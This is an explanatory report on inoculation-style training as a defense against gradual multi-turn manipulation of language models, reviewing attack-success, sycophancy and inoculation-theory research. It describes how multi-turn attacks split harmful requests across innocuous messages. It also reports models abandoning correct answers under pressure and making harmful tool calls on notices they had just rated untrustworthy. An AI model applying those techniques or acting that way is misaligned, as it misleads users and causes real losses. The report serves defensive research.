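# Inoculation-Style Training as a Defense Against Gradual Conversational Manipulation of Language Models

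## What is gradual conversational manipulation, and why would exposure in training help?

Gradual conversational manipulation is the steering of a language model, over several turns, toward an answer or action that it would reject if someone asked for it directly. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are built on language models, to correct false claims and refuse requests for harmful help. This training mostly works against a single message, but it works less well when the same pressure is spread over several messages. When someone seeks harmful help this way, the attempt is called a multi-turn attack. One proposed defense, which draws on the psychology of persuasion, is to include manipulation attempts in the training, each paired with the response the model should give.

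### How a conversation shapes the next reply

A chat model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change while a user talks to it. At each turn, the software feeds the model the whole transcript so far, including the model's own earlier replies, and the model uses it to predict the next token. If a user draws out a small concession at turn two, that concession becomes part of the input for every later turn.

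Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated this effect by changing a single token. Armstrong fixed a model's first answer to a yes/no question ("Is chess a sport?") and then asked a different question about the same thing. The effect of the first answer is the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the model says "yes" to the second question after a first "yes", minus the same log-odds after a first "no". A positive difference means that the first answer makes the same second answer more likely. Armstrong ran 3,600 question pairs through 22 models with public weights. In every model, a single direction in the internal activations, shared across topics, accounted for most of the effect. Removing it left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random direction left the effect largely intact. No one had asked the models to be consistent. For some question pairs, though,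 the first answer made the opposite second answer more likely, and in one small model a change to the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) reversed the sign of the circuit involved. The experiment also used one-word survey answers, which are very different from a real argument.

Longer exchanges can also change models' positions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models argue over moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. After open debate, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 24.9%. In one-sided persuasion, stated positions changed early and then settled, while the models' choices of tools kept shifting over later rounds. These results are for 2025 models, and they measure how far conversation can shift a model rather than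 how often it does damage, since changing position on a moral dilemma is not necessarily a mistake.

### What a manipulator may be after

Gradual manipulation may target a factual answer, a refusal or an action, and a defense that protects one may not protect the others. A user who targets a factual answer wants the model to endorse something false. Researchers usually classify this as sycophancy, the tendency of models to give way to a user's opinion. A user who targets a refusal wants content that the model has been declining to produce. Actions become a target when the model works as an agent, with tools that can send payments, change records or run code.

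A model's good behavior in text is weak evidence of how it will act with tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models the same harmful requests with and without tools. Of the requests each model refused in plain chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to a forbidden tool call when tools were available. Command R's rate was low partly because it seldom called any tool. The tool prompts also named specific tools, so wording may explain part of the gap between chat and tool use. The study tested single requests, but longer tasks are more difficult because, as *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) points out, harmful intent may show only when someone considers the earlier requests and tool calls together.

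Escalation toward any of these targets tends to follow a few patterns. A user may start with a small, acceptable request and treat the model's help as a precedent for a larger one. Or the conversation may start on a neutral topic and drift in steps small enough that no single message looks out of place. Or the user may keep applying social pressure by repeating the objection, sounding disappointed, or claiming authority. The first two patterns use what the model has already written, but social pressure can work without any new content.

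### A correct fact lost in five turns

A harmless invented example shows the structure. Its steps come from SycEval, a sycophancy test by Fanous and colleagues. As *FIGS* (2026) describes it, SycEval has four strengths of rebuttal: plain contradiction, claimed expertise, a justification and a fabricated citation. SycEval delivers each as a single challenge, while this example uses them one after another.

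A user asks which planet has the hottest surface, and the model correctly answers Venus, whose thick atmosphere traps heat. In the second turn, the user says this is wrong and the answer is Mercury. The model apologizes for the confusion but still answers Venus. The user then mentions having taught astronomy for years, and the model repeats its answer but concedes that it may depend on what "hottest" means. In the fourth turn, the user argues that Mercury must be hottest because it is closest to the Sun. The premise is true but the conclusion does not follow, yet the model compromises by calling Mercury the hottest "in terms of sunlight". In the fifth turn, the user cites a recent survey that does not exist, and the model thanks the user and changes its answer to Mercury.

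The user never supplied evidence. But by the last turn the model had apologized, hedged and partly agreed, and giving in was an easy way to continue the transcript.

Current models would rarely lose this particular argument. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put eight recent models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, through three turns of pushback on 200 questions. On easily checked facts, the models ended up adopting the user's wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations. On logic puzzles, they did so in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute the user's answer and in 48.0% when refuting it took twelve or sixteen. On the harder puzzles, models gave way in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and in 35.5% about puzzles they could not, so they were mostly not abandoning answers they knew. Two of the models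 were run again at maximum reasoning, and neither conceded any reasoning problems.

In the same experiment, 84% of the concessions still standing at the end first appeared right after the first push, which counts against the word "gradual". Fallacies or emotional appeals worked slightly less well than plain repetition. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, also saw early successes with harmful requests, with three of four coming in the first round, though the pilot had only fifteen conversations. Yang and colleagues' script repeated one claim for three turns, so we can infer little from it about requests that drift or grow. The early concessions still matter for any training remedy, since a model that yields because it cannot work out the answer will not learn the answer from practice at holding firm, and may learn to hold firm when it is wrong.

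### The training methods and the two scores

Developers mostly use three methods to train models to be firm. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they give the model example prompts with good responses, and training raises the probability of each token in those responses, so the model learns to imitate them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one not. It makes the preferred response more likely, and the other less likely, than they were under the starting model.

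In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be a fixed rule, another language model, or a model of human preferences. RL with a model of human preferences is a common variant called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful response. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note that this rate depends on the assumed attacker, the number of attempts, the judge and the defenses in place, so rates from different papers are seldom directly comparable. A model could also bring the rate to zero by refusing everything, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which is how often a model turns down a legitimate request because it resembles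 a harmful one. A model's scores on different safety tests can change independently. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused and did about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn tests, but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models.

### Why training on single messages leaves a gap

Cisco's *Proprietary problems* reports that single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% of the time against GPT-5.4. Multi-turn attacks raised those rates to 11.16% and 24.68%. There is little doubt that multi-turn attacks succeed more often, but gradual pressure may account for only part of the increase, since Cisco sells security products and a longer conversation gives an attacker more tries.

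When a harmful request comes in a single message, its intent is obvious. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *ShallowDefend* that a multi-turn attacker can spread the request across several messages so that each looks innocuous. A model rewarded in training for spotting individual harmful messages then has nothing to detect.

The other reason is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with counterparts without safety training, token by token, on harmful replies. The models differed sharply over the first few tokens and far less after that, a pattern the paper calls shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Without safety training, Llama-2-7B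 gave harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions, but this fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the researchers started its reply with one of several stock refusals. When a safety-trained model's reply began with compliant text, the chance of harmful content rose from near zero to over 50% as that text got longer.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write examples for SFT do not write replies that start to help with something harmful and then stop. In RL, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the scorer has nothing to penalize later in the reply. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A language model tends to continue in the direction its text has already taken. Suppose that after "I cannot help with" the untrained model already gives each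 following token of the refusal a probability above 1 − ε. Then the gradient of those probabilities, which training uses to adjust the weights, is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. When ε is near zero, the model has almost nothing left to learn from the later tokens, so both SFT and DPO mainly affect the first few. The probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured were nearer one half than one, so the derivation describes an idealized form of this tendency.

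Training can change how shallow a model's safety alignment is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its method of training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO, with much of the gain well past the opening of the reply. According to *First Token Matters* (2026), models that reason before answering typically begin with words such as "Okay" that launch the reasoning, whether or not the reply ends in refusal. For these models, the absence of "I cannot" at the start is therefore little help in predicting how the reply will end.

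Ma and colleagues connect the opening words of a reply to multi-turn manipulation. An attacker steers the conversation until the natural way to begin the next reply is a helpful one, and the model no longer starts the refusal it learned. The training data probably has the same kind of gap within replies and across conversations. Training examples seldom show a reply that starts to comply and then refuses, and single-message training never shows a conversation in which the model has already half agreed and now has to stop.

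### What developers report about long conversations

Safeguards can weaken without an attacker. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), a post about users in distress, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. OpenAI gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that goes against the safeguards.

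The company has since reported progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites OpenAI's figure that an updated GPT-5 is over 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described training aimed at risk that becomes clear only over time. Safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases where the danger was to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so these figures show improvement but not how often the responses were safe.

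*AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports on more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations simulated by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior. Leading models were less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most would still help with related writing tasks when the user's distress was apparent.

### The proposal

Inoculation-style training would add the missing conversations to the training data. Its name comes from inoculation theory, William McGuire's account of how exposure to a weakened, refuted argument makes people harder to persuade later. Developers would collect or generate manipulation attempts, including conversations several turns in where the model has already made concessions. They would pair each attempt with the right response, such as maintaining a correct factual claim, refusing a request or not making a tool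 call, and could train the model using SFT, DPO or RL. The hope is that the model learns to recognize manipulation and recover from it, including in attempts it has not seen before. It might instead learn only the surface features of the training examples, or become suspicious of all users, including those who are right. The method needs to produce discernment, the ability to tell manipulation from a legitimate correction or request, and a lower attack success rate alone cannot show that. Inoculation prompting is a different technique, in which training prompts ask for a bad behavior so that the model does not show it when nobody asks.

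## What does inoculation do for people, and what does it predict for models?

Inoculation theory began as an explanation of why people give up beliefs they have never had to defend. McGuire, a social psychologist, called these beliefs cultural truisms and studied everyday health advice, such as brushing one's teeth after every meal or seeing a doctor once a year. He thought that people protect their beliefs mostly by avoiding counterarguments and only rarely by building reasons for them. When everyone around them agrees, avoidance is easy, and it leaves them confident but unpractised at defending what they believe. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, compared them to people raised in a germ-free environment.

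McGuire's treatment has two parts. The first is threat, the realization that a belief is open to attack, which can come from a forewarning or from meeting a counterargument. The second is refutation in advance, in which the person reads a weakened counterargument together with the reasons it fails. In McGuire's account, refutation provides most of the protection against arguments the treatment has already answered. It is of little direct use against new arguments, where protection depends on threat, which pushes people to look for support for their belief. He therefore expected little from supportive material, which gives reasons for the belief without mentioning objections, because people who have never heard a truism questioned see no need for reasons.

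### The 1961 experiment and its replication

McGuire and Papageorgis tested the idea on students in 1961, using four truisms. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) reports that some treatments raised counterarguments and refuted them, some gave only supporting arguments, and, for comparison, some beliefs got no treatment. A few days later the students read a strong attack. They rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale, and the averages started above 13. Beliefs fell least when the students had seen counterarguments refuted, and it made no difference whether they had read the material or written it themselves.

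The original report gave too few statistics to show how large the effect was, so Fransen and colleagues ran the experiment again with 679 Dutch students. They used two beliefs, one about the benefits of antibiotics and one about the importance of investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the treatment. These are the average scores:

| Treatment | Before the attack | After the attack | Drop |
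|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Refuted counterarguments | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |

Supporting arguments gave no protection. With refuted counterarguments, the drop was more than a third smaller than with no treatment, but the inoculated students also started slightly lower and ended only 0.6 points above the untreated group. The effect also varied by topic. On education, inoculated students lost 1.74 points and untreated students lost 3.04. On antibiotics, inoculated students lost 1.06 points and untreated students lost 1.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the antibiotics essays, which date from McGuire's time, may be less credible now that newer information is available.

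The gains are typical of the field. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Banas and Rains found that inoculation had an advantage of f = 0.21 over no treatment and f = 0.11 over supporting arguments. f compares the spread between group averages with the spread within groups, and by convention 0.10 is small and 0.25 is medium. Only about half of the studies they pooled included supporting arguments as a comparison, even though McGuire's theory depends on the result of that comparison.

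### Arguments that nobody refuted in advance

A defense that works only against the arguments it covers would be of limited use. In his 1961 follow-up, McGuire gave 168 students messages that refuted two counterarguments to a health belief. He then attacked the belief with either the same two counterarguments or two new ones. For the belief in yearly check-ups, for example, one message refuted the objections that they would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialization, while the new attack argued that they would encourage hypochondria and lead people to put off seeing a doctor until the next check-up.

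Students' belief scores averaged 12.44 without any attack and 9.94 after an attack with no defense. Students who had first read a refutation of the same arguments averaged 12.16. But when the attack used new arguments, students who had read only refutations averaged 9.96, no better than those with no defense. Those who had read only supporting arguments averaged 10.54, which was not a significant improvement either. Only students who had read both resisted the new arguments, averaging 11.25. McGuire's explanation was that the refutations had shaken the students' confidence enough for them to take the supporting arguments seriously.

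When no attack followed, supporting arguments raised belief more than any other treatment, to 13.48. So how strongly people held an unchallenged belief was a poor guide to how well it would survive an attack.

Other studies did find some protection against new arguments. McGuire cited two earlier ones in which refutation gave such protection, though less than against the arguments it had covered. Komissarov (2026) notes in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that Banas and Rains found resistance to counterarguments the treatment had not mentioned, which researchers call umbrella protection. Refutation alone may have failed in McGuire's follow-up partly because the attack came in the same two-hour session, which left students no time to find support of their own.

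### Games and videos that teach techniques

Refuting falsehoods is slow because each one needs its own refutation. The psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden tried instead to teach people the techniques that many falsehoods share. In their online game *Bad News*, the player plays a fake-news producer who has to gain followers without losing credibility. Over about 15 minutes, the player uses six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarization, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19, covers three techniques.

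Fransen and colleagues argue that the games are a different treatment from McGuire's essays, which strengthened a particular belief by making people think about it. The games train people to recognize manipulation, but someone can recognize a manipulative message and still be influenced by it.

In the first test of the game *Bad News*, published in 2019, more than 14,000 players rated the reliability of three false and two true items before and after playing. Ratings of the false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the true ones barely changed. The test had no control group. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) added a control group that played a different game, and found that *Bad News* made players better at spotting manipulation techniques in 18 fake headlines.

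The researchers also made 90-second videos, each about one technique, such as scapegoating or false dichotomies. According to Komissarov, a YouTube campaign showed them to about 5.4 million users at roughly five cents a view, and viewers were better at identifying the techniques afterwards. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants, reports that inoculation lowered the credibility of misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations and people's willingness to share it by 0.23.

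Much of this evidence doesn't show whether people got better at spotting manipulation or just became more distrustful. A player who came out of the game distrusting everything would also rate false headlines as less reliable. The YouTube test asked viewers to name the technique in a manipulative statement but included no harmless statements, as Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) point out in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*. It therefore can't show whether viewers had also begun to see manipulation where there was none.

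### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates better judgment from greater suspicion. Suppose each headline gives a reader an impression of falseness, and false headlines give a stronger impression on average, with considerable overlap. The reader calls a headline false when the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of true and false headlines, in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages.

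Two observed rates are enough to estimate both. Let H be the share of false headlines that the reader calls false (the hit rate) and F the share of true headlines that the reader also calls false (the false alarm rate). The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then, if both kinds of impression follow a normal curve with the same spread,

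d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A c of zero is neutral, and a negative c means that the reader is quick to call things false. (Studies that ask readers to detect truth reverse the sign.) Imagine a reader who judges 100 false and 100 true headlines, and two courses the reader might then take:

| | False headlines called false | True headlines called false | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |
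| After course A | 84 | 50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| After course B | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |

Course A did not teach the reader to tell true headlines from false ones, and it reduced the share of correct answers from 69% to 67%. It would still score as well as the other course in a study that tested only false headlines.

The damage is greater outside the laboratory, where most news is true. If 100 out of 1,000 headlines were false, course A would lead a reader to catch 15 more of the false ones but wrongly reject 171 more of the true ones.

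Studies need to test both true and false headlines, but a common way of comparing the ratings is misleading. Researchers often subtract the average rating of false headlines from the average for true ones and treat a larger gap as better discernment. In an example by Higham and colleagues that used a seven-point scale, sensitivity (the ability to tell true from false) never changed, yet stricter thresholds alone raised the gap from 0.997 to 1.184, and heavier use of the ends of the scale raised it to 2.180. They recommend the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. AUC runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgment, and it hardly changed in their example.

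### Do the games improve judgment?

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied this measure to five published studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. One was an experiment by Basol and colleagues, who had collected ratings of true headlines but not reported them. Players' AUC in that experiment went from 0.73 to 0.75, a change that could easily be due to chance, while their tendency to call headlines false rose clearly. In a controlled test of *Go Viral!*, AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.89 among players, but also from 0.84 to 0.86 in the control group.

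The large 2019 study did show a gain, from 0.88 to 0.91. However, it used invented false items and true items from major news events. Many players would already have known that the true items were true, so those ratings had little room to change.

A study in India tested 1,002 people on real Indian headlines and found a gain of 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. Both the gain and the rise in suspicion disappeared. Their sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 but could have missed a much smaller one.

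Seabrooke and colleagues also list later tests of *Bad News*. In the largest, by Leder and colleagues, people who only played the game became more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. People who also did exercises with feedback improved by only 0.06 standard deviations.

Proponents of inoculation answered with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination and did not make people more suspicious overall. Yet *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which pools 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reports that inoculation did not improve discrimination and led people to use a stricter criterion,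 which means they were more suspicious overall.

All 33 experiments in the favorable analysis came from one extended research group, as Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation*. If they shared a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, more experiments like them would not remove it. Stafford still became more inclined to think that inoculation works, which seems reasonable, especially since *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* describes three preregistered trials in which players of a vaccine game became better at telling misinformation from other content. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that some versions of inoculation improve judgment and others mainly increase doubt.

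One cause of the difference may be that a manipulative style is only a rough sign of falsehood, since true reports can be emotional and false ones can be dry. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) found that teaching people about emotional manipulation helped them tell true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) likewise paired their lesson on persuasion strategies with a reminder that persuasion does not prove a claim false.

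### How long the protection lasts

The replication of McGuire's experiment found protection after two to seven days. Banas and Rains's meta-analysis suggests that protection weakens after about 13 days, though few studies used long delays. In *Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2026) argue that how long protection lasts depends chiefly on how long people remember what they learned, and that booster sessions extend it. Simple forgetting does not explain a result in *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions*, where gains in discrimination appeared only after three to four weeks, along with a stricter criterion.

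### From people to models

Most parts of the theory have a rough counterpart in training a language model:

| Inoculation theory | Model training |
|---|---|
| A belief that nobody has challenged | A correct answer or refusal learned from single messages |
| Threat | No direct counterpart; a forewarning in the system prompt comes closest |
| A weakened counterargument | A manipulation attempt in a training conversation |
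| Its refutation | The response that training makes more likely |
| Supporting arguments | Correct facts and plain refusals, with no pressure |
| A booster session | The same kind of examples in later training |

The first row fits best. Much like McGuire's students, a model trained on single messages performs well until someone pushes back. McGuire also found that confidence before a challenge did not predict resistance to it. Similarly, some models refuse a direct request and then give in over several turns.

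The analogy is weaker when it comes to how people and models gain protection. A person who reads a refutation still has to remember it, believe it and use it at the right moment. SFT, DPO and RL all change the model's responses directly. We should therefore expect a model to improve on the attacks it trained on, so improvement there is little evidence for inoculation theory. Results on attacks left out of training are far more informative.

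Training also requires no felt threat, since the algorithm adjusts the weights whether or not anything in the model resembles alarm. McGuire attributes protection against new arguments to threat, so without it his theory gives little reason to expect that a model will resist attacks it has not seen. Any such protection would have to come from similarities among the attacks and the variety of the training examples. These may well be enough, but the experiments on people cannot show that they are.

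Model training can also use stronger attacks than human inoculation does. McGuire weakened his counterarguments because a strong one might have persuaded the reader before the refutation took effect. A developer can train a model on attacks that already succeed against it, and adversarial training searches for the attacks that work best. In SFT, the developer can apply the training signal to the response alone, so the model is trained to answer the attack but not to write it.

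A model's weights do not fade over days or weeks. If a model loses its protection, the likely cause is later training on other material, which can overwrite what it learned earlier. The weakening of safeguards over a long conversation is a separate problem.

A more serious problem is that McGuire's experiments always counted keeping the belief as success. A student who ignored every argument on the subject, including sound ones, would have looked perfectly inoculated. One of his truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year to check for tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend. Protecting that belief would have kept people from accepting a correction they needed. A chatbot that talks to millions of users will often be wrong when a user disagrees with it, so resistance alone is a poor goal for it.

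### Four predictions

Taken together, the theory and the later human research suggest four things to look for in models.

1. Refuted attacks should protect better than supportive material alone. A model trained on manipulation attempts with good responses should hold up better than one trained on the same amount of correct facts and plain refusals. This has the firmest support in people, though the pooled effect is small. A fair test has to include the supportive-only model, because comparing an inoculated model with an untrained one cannot separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of extra training.

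2. Protection should extend to attacks that were not in the training data. The human evidence is favorable on average, but McGuire's follow-up suggests that refutations need supporting reasons alongside them. A model may therefore do better on new attacks if its training responses explain why the claim is false or the request harmful, and do not merely hold the line.

3. Discernment should improve, and not only suspicion. Here the human studies conflict. To test it in models, researchers need sound corrections and legitimate requests mixed in with the manipulation, and they should look for a higher d′ with little change in c. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* reports that paying people for accuracy improved their discrimination without making them stricter. RL could do something similar by rewarding a model for accepting good corrections as well as for rejecting bad ones.

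4. Protection should fade without repetition. For a model, that means losing resistance during later training that contains no manipulation attempts, and keeping or regaining it when developers mix some back in. If resistance survived long stretches of unrelated training, models would differ from people in a useful way.

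## Does exposure to labelled falsehoods make a model harder to mislead?

The closest applications of McGuire's idea to language models test them on single documents. Researchers give a model falsehoods with corrections, or a description of how falsehoods persuade, either in the prompt or through training. The model then judges a claim, article or notice it has not seen, and in some experiments a user asks it to act afterwards. These studies can show whether exposure to falsehoods helps a model handle new ones, but because none involves a long conversation, they cannot show how long it would resist someone who keeps pushing.

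### Model immunization

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposed that developers deliberately train models on falsehoods. Van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko took up this call in a 2026 commentary. The paper's method, model immunization, is supervised fine-tuning on claims that fact-checkers have debunked, each labelled as false and paired with a correction. The training rewards the model for giving the correction or declining, and penalizes it for repeating or endorsing the claim. These examples make up 5–10% of the training tokens, and the rest is truthful material.

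Raza and colleagues argue that models learn from the internet both false facts and the phrasing that makes falsehoods persuasive, such as "some experts believe" or a reference to a study that does not exist. Deleting false claims from the training data would leave those habits of phrasing in place. Like the designers of *Bad News*, they hope to teach a pattern that carries over to claims nobody has refuted yet.

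A model trained on falsehoods may learn a claim as true if its label is missing or wrong. Raza and colleagues therefore want developers to keep the false claims in a separate store, where reviewers check each one and attach a correction before training. They also want logs of where each claim came from and how developers used it. They recommend that the collection cover many subjects and languages but stick to clearly discredited claims, with extra human oversight for contested ones. These safeguards are proposals, and the experiments mainly test how much false material to use and whether the effect transfers between subjects.

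For the main experiment, the researchers mixed 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with 30,609 question-and-answer pairs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The false claims made up 5% of the examples. They trained four small open-weight models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on this mixture. On 200 false claims left out of training, the average rejection rate rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only half a point.

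Increasing the dose had diminishing returns. Mistral-7B's rejection rate rose from 47.5% to 79.0% with a 5% dose, 83.5% with 10% and 85.0% with 20%. Its MMLU score fell from 58.4 to 57.1 with a 10% dose and 55.2 with 20%, so the researchers recommend a dose of 5% to 10%.

Raza and colleagues also trained a model on health claims alone. It rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of science claims and 61.8% of political claims. Some of the protection probably carried over to the other subjects, since the four untrained models rejected only 41.5% to 51.0% of the mixed claims. The amount of transfer is uncertain because they do not give untrained rates for each subject.

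This evidence has two gaps. The trained models were compared only with untouched models, not with models given the same amount of training on truthful material alone. The rejection test also contained no true claims, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The training mix may have encouraged rejecting everything, since the truthful examples were questions about passages and the free-standing claims were all false. Raza and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a model trained heavily on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all.

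### Distrusting a notice and acting on it anyway

A model may reject a claim in words and still act on it. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tested this with 196 false notices, each paired with a genuine notice from the same fictional organization. Of the false notices, 79 were ordinary scams seeking credentials or money. The other 117 gave false information about schedules, locations or procedures, which the researchers call logistics.

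In each trial, the model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked it to take the action described in the notice, and the model could use simulated tools to submit a form, send a payment, message people or add a calendar event. Kanaan and colleagues counted a trial as harmful if the model made a complete tool call with the details that would cause the loss. For genuine notices, the correct response was to make the requested tool call.

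Models often acted on notices they had just rated untrustworthy. After rating a false notice 3 or lower, Gemini-3.6-Flash still carried out the harmful action in 27% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 63%, Gemma-2-27B in 67%, Gemma-2-9B in 73% and Qwen3-14B in 99%. Gupta and colleagues had found a similar mismatch, in which models refused a request in chat but made the forbidden tool call. Here the mismatch appeared within one conversation, right after the low rating.

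Acting on a logistics notice is a less serious failure than acting on a request for credentials or payment, because a model cannot check an invented organization's schedule. The scoring also did not separate actions that came with a warning from those that did not. Gemini acted on 48% of the logistics notices but refused every request involving credentials or payments, so all its failures were the less serious kind. Without any defense, Gemma-2-27B acted on 34% of the credential and payment notices, Llama on 48%, Gemma-2-9B on 65% and Qwen3 on 99%.

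The user's request affected harmful actions more than the notice's credibility did. In one variation, the user forwarded the notice with the relevant details and left the model to decide what to do. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, though legitimate ones fell about as much. In another, the researchers added spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam. The average credibility rating dropped by almost one point, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Teaching models to spot suspicious text might therefore change their ratings far more than their behavior.

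Even asking the model to rate a message before acting on it reduced harmful actions. When Kanaan and colleagues left the question out, the rate of harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, and by 27 points for credential and payment notices. Gemini's rate rose from 29% to 48%. Real users seldom ask for such a rating, so the higher figures better reflect ordinary use.

### A warning does as well as an example

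Kanaan and colleagues then compared a forewarning with prebunks. The 44-word forewarning told the model that urgent deadlines, account checks and fee requests are common in fraud, and that it should verify such claims independently. A prebunk also gives misleading examples and explains what is wrong with them, so these messages were about 200 words long. The examples were written like news reports in one version and as instructions to the reader, like the test notices, in another. The control was an unrelated message of similar length.

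The table shows how often each model acted when it had rated the notice first. Kanaan and colleagues ran each notice once per condition.

| Model | False notices, no defense | False, forewarning | False, report-style prebunk | False, instruction-style prebunk | Genuine notices, no defense | Genuine, forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 62% | 63% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 81% | 82% | 99% | 97% |
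| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 56% | 57% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 16% | 11% | 89% | 48% |

Compared with the unrelated message, the forewarning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 points in four of the models. Its effect on Qwen3 was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither prebunk did better than the forewarning on any model, and on Llama both did significantly worse. In McGuire's terms, adding a refutation to the threat brought no further benefit.

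Poor examples may be part of the reason. Another language model had selected the report-style texts for sounding credible and shareable. When two people checked 150 of them, they judged 114 to be true and none to be verifiably false, so a prebunk made from such texts has little falsehood to refute. But this lack of falsehoods cannot explain why the instruction-style prebunk failed, because its examples came from the same batch of deliberately false notices as the test items.

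In an earlier, smaller experiment by the same team, a prebunk with an example worked better than a forewarning, but only for Gemma-2-27B. The experiment used twenty notices written by the researchers and a short prebunk containing one constructed example. Gemma-2-27B's harmful actions fell from 77% to 23% with the prebunk and to 44% with the forewarning, and it still completed about 90% of genuine requests with either message. Gemma-2-9B did equally well with both. Llama made fewer harmful calls with the forewarning (20%, against 32% with the prebunk), but it also completed only 44% of genuine requests, against 60% with the prebunk and 79% with neither. The forewarning may have led to fewer harmful calls mainly because it made Llama more reluctant to use tools.

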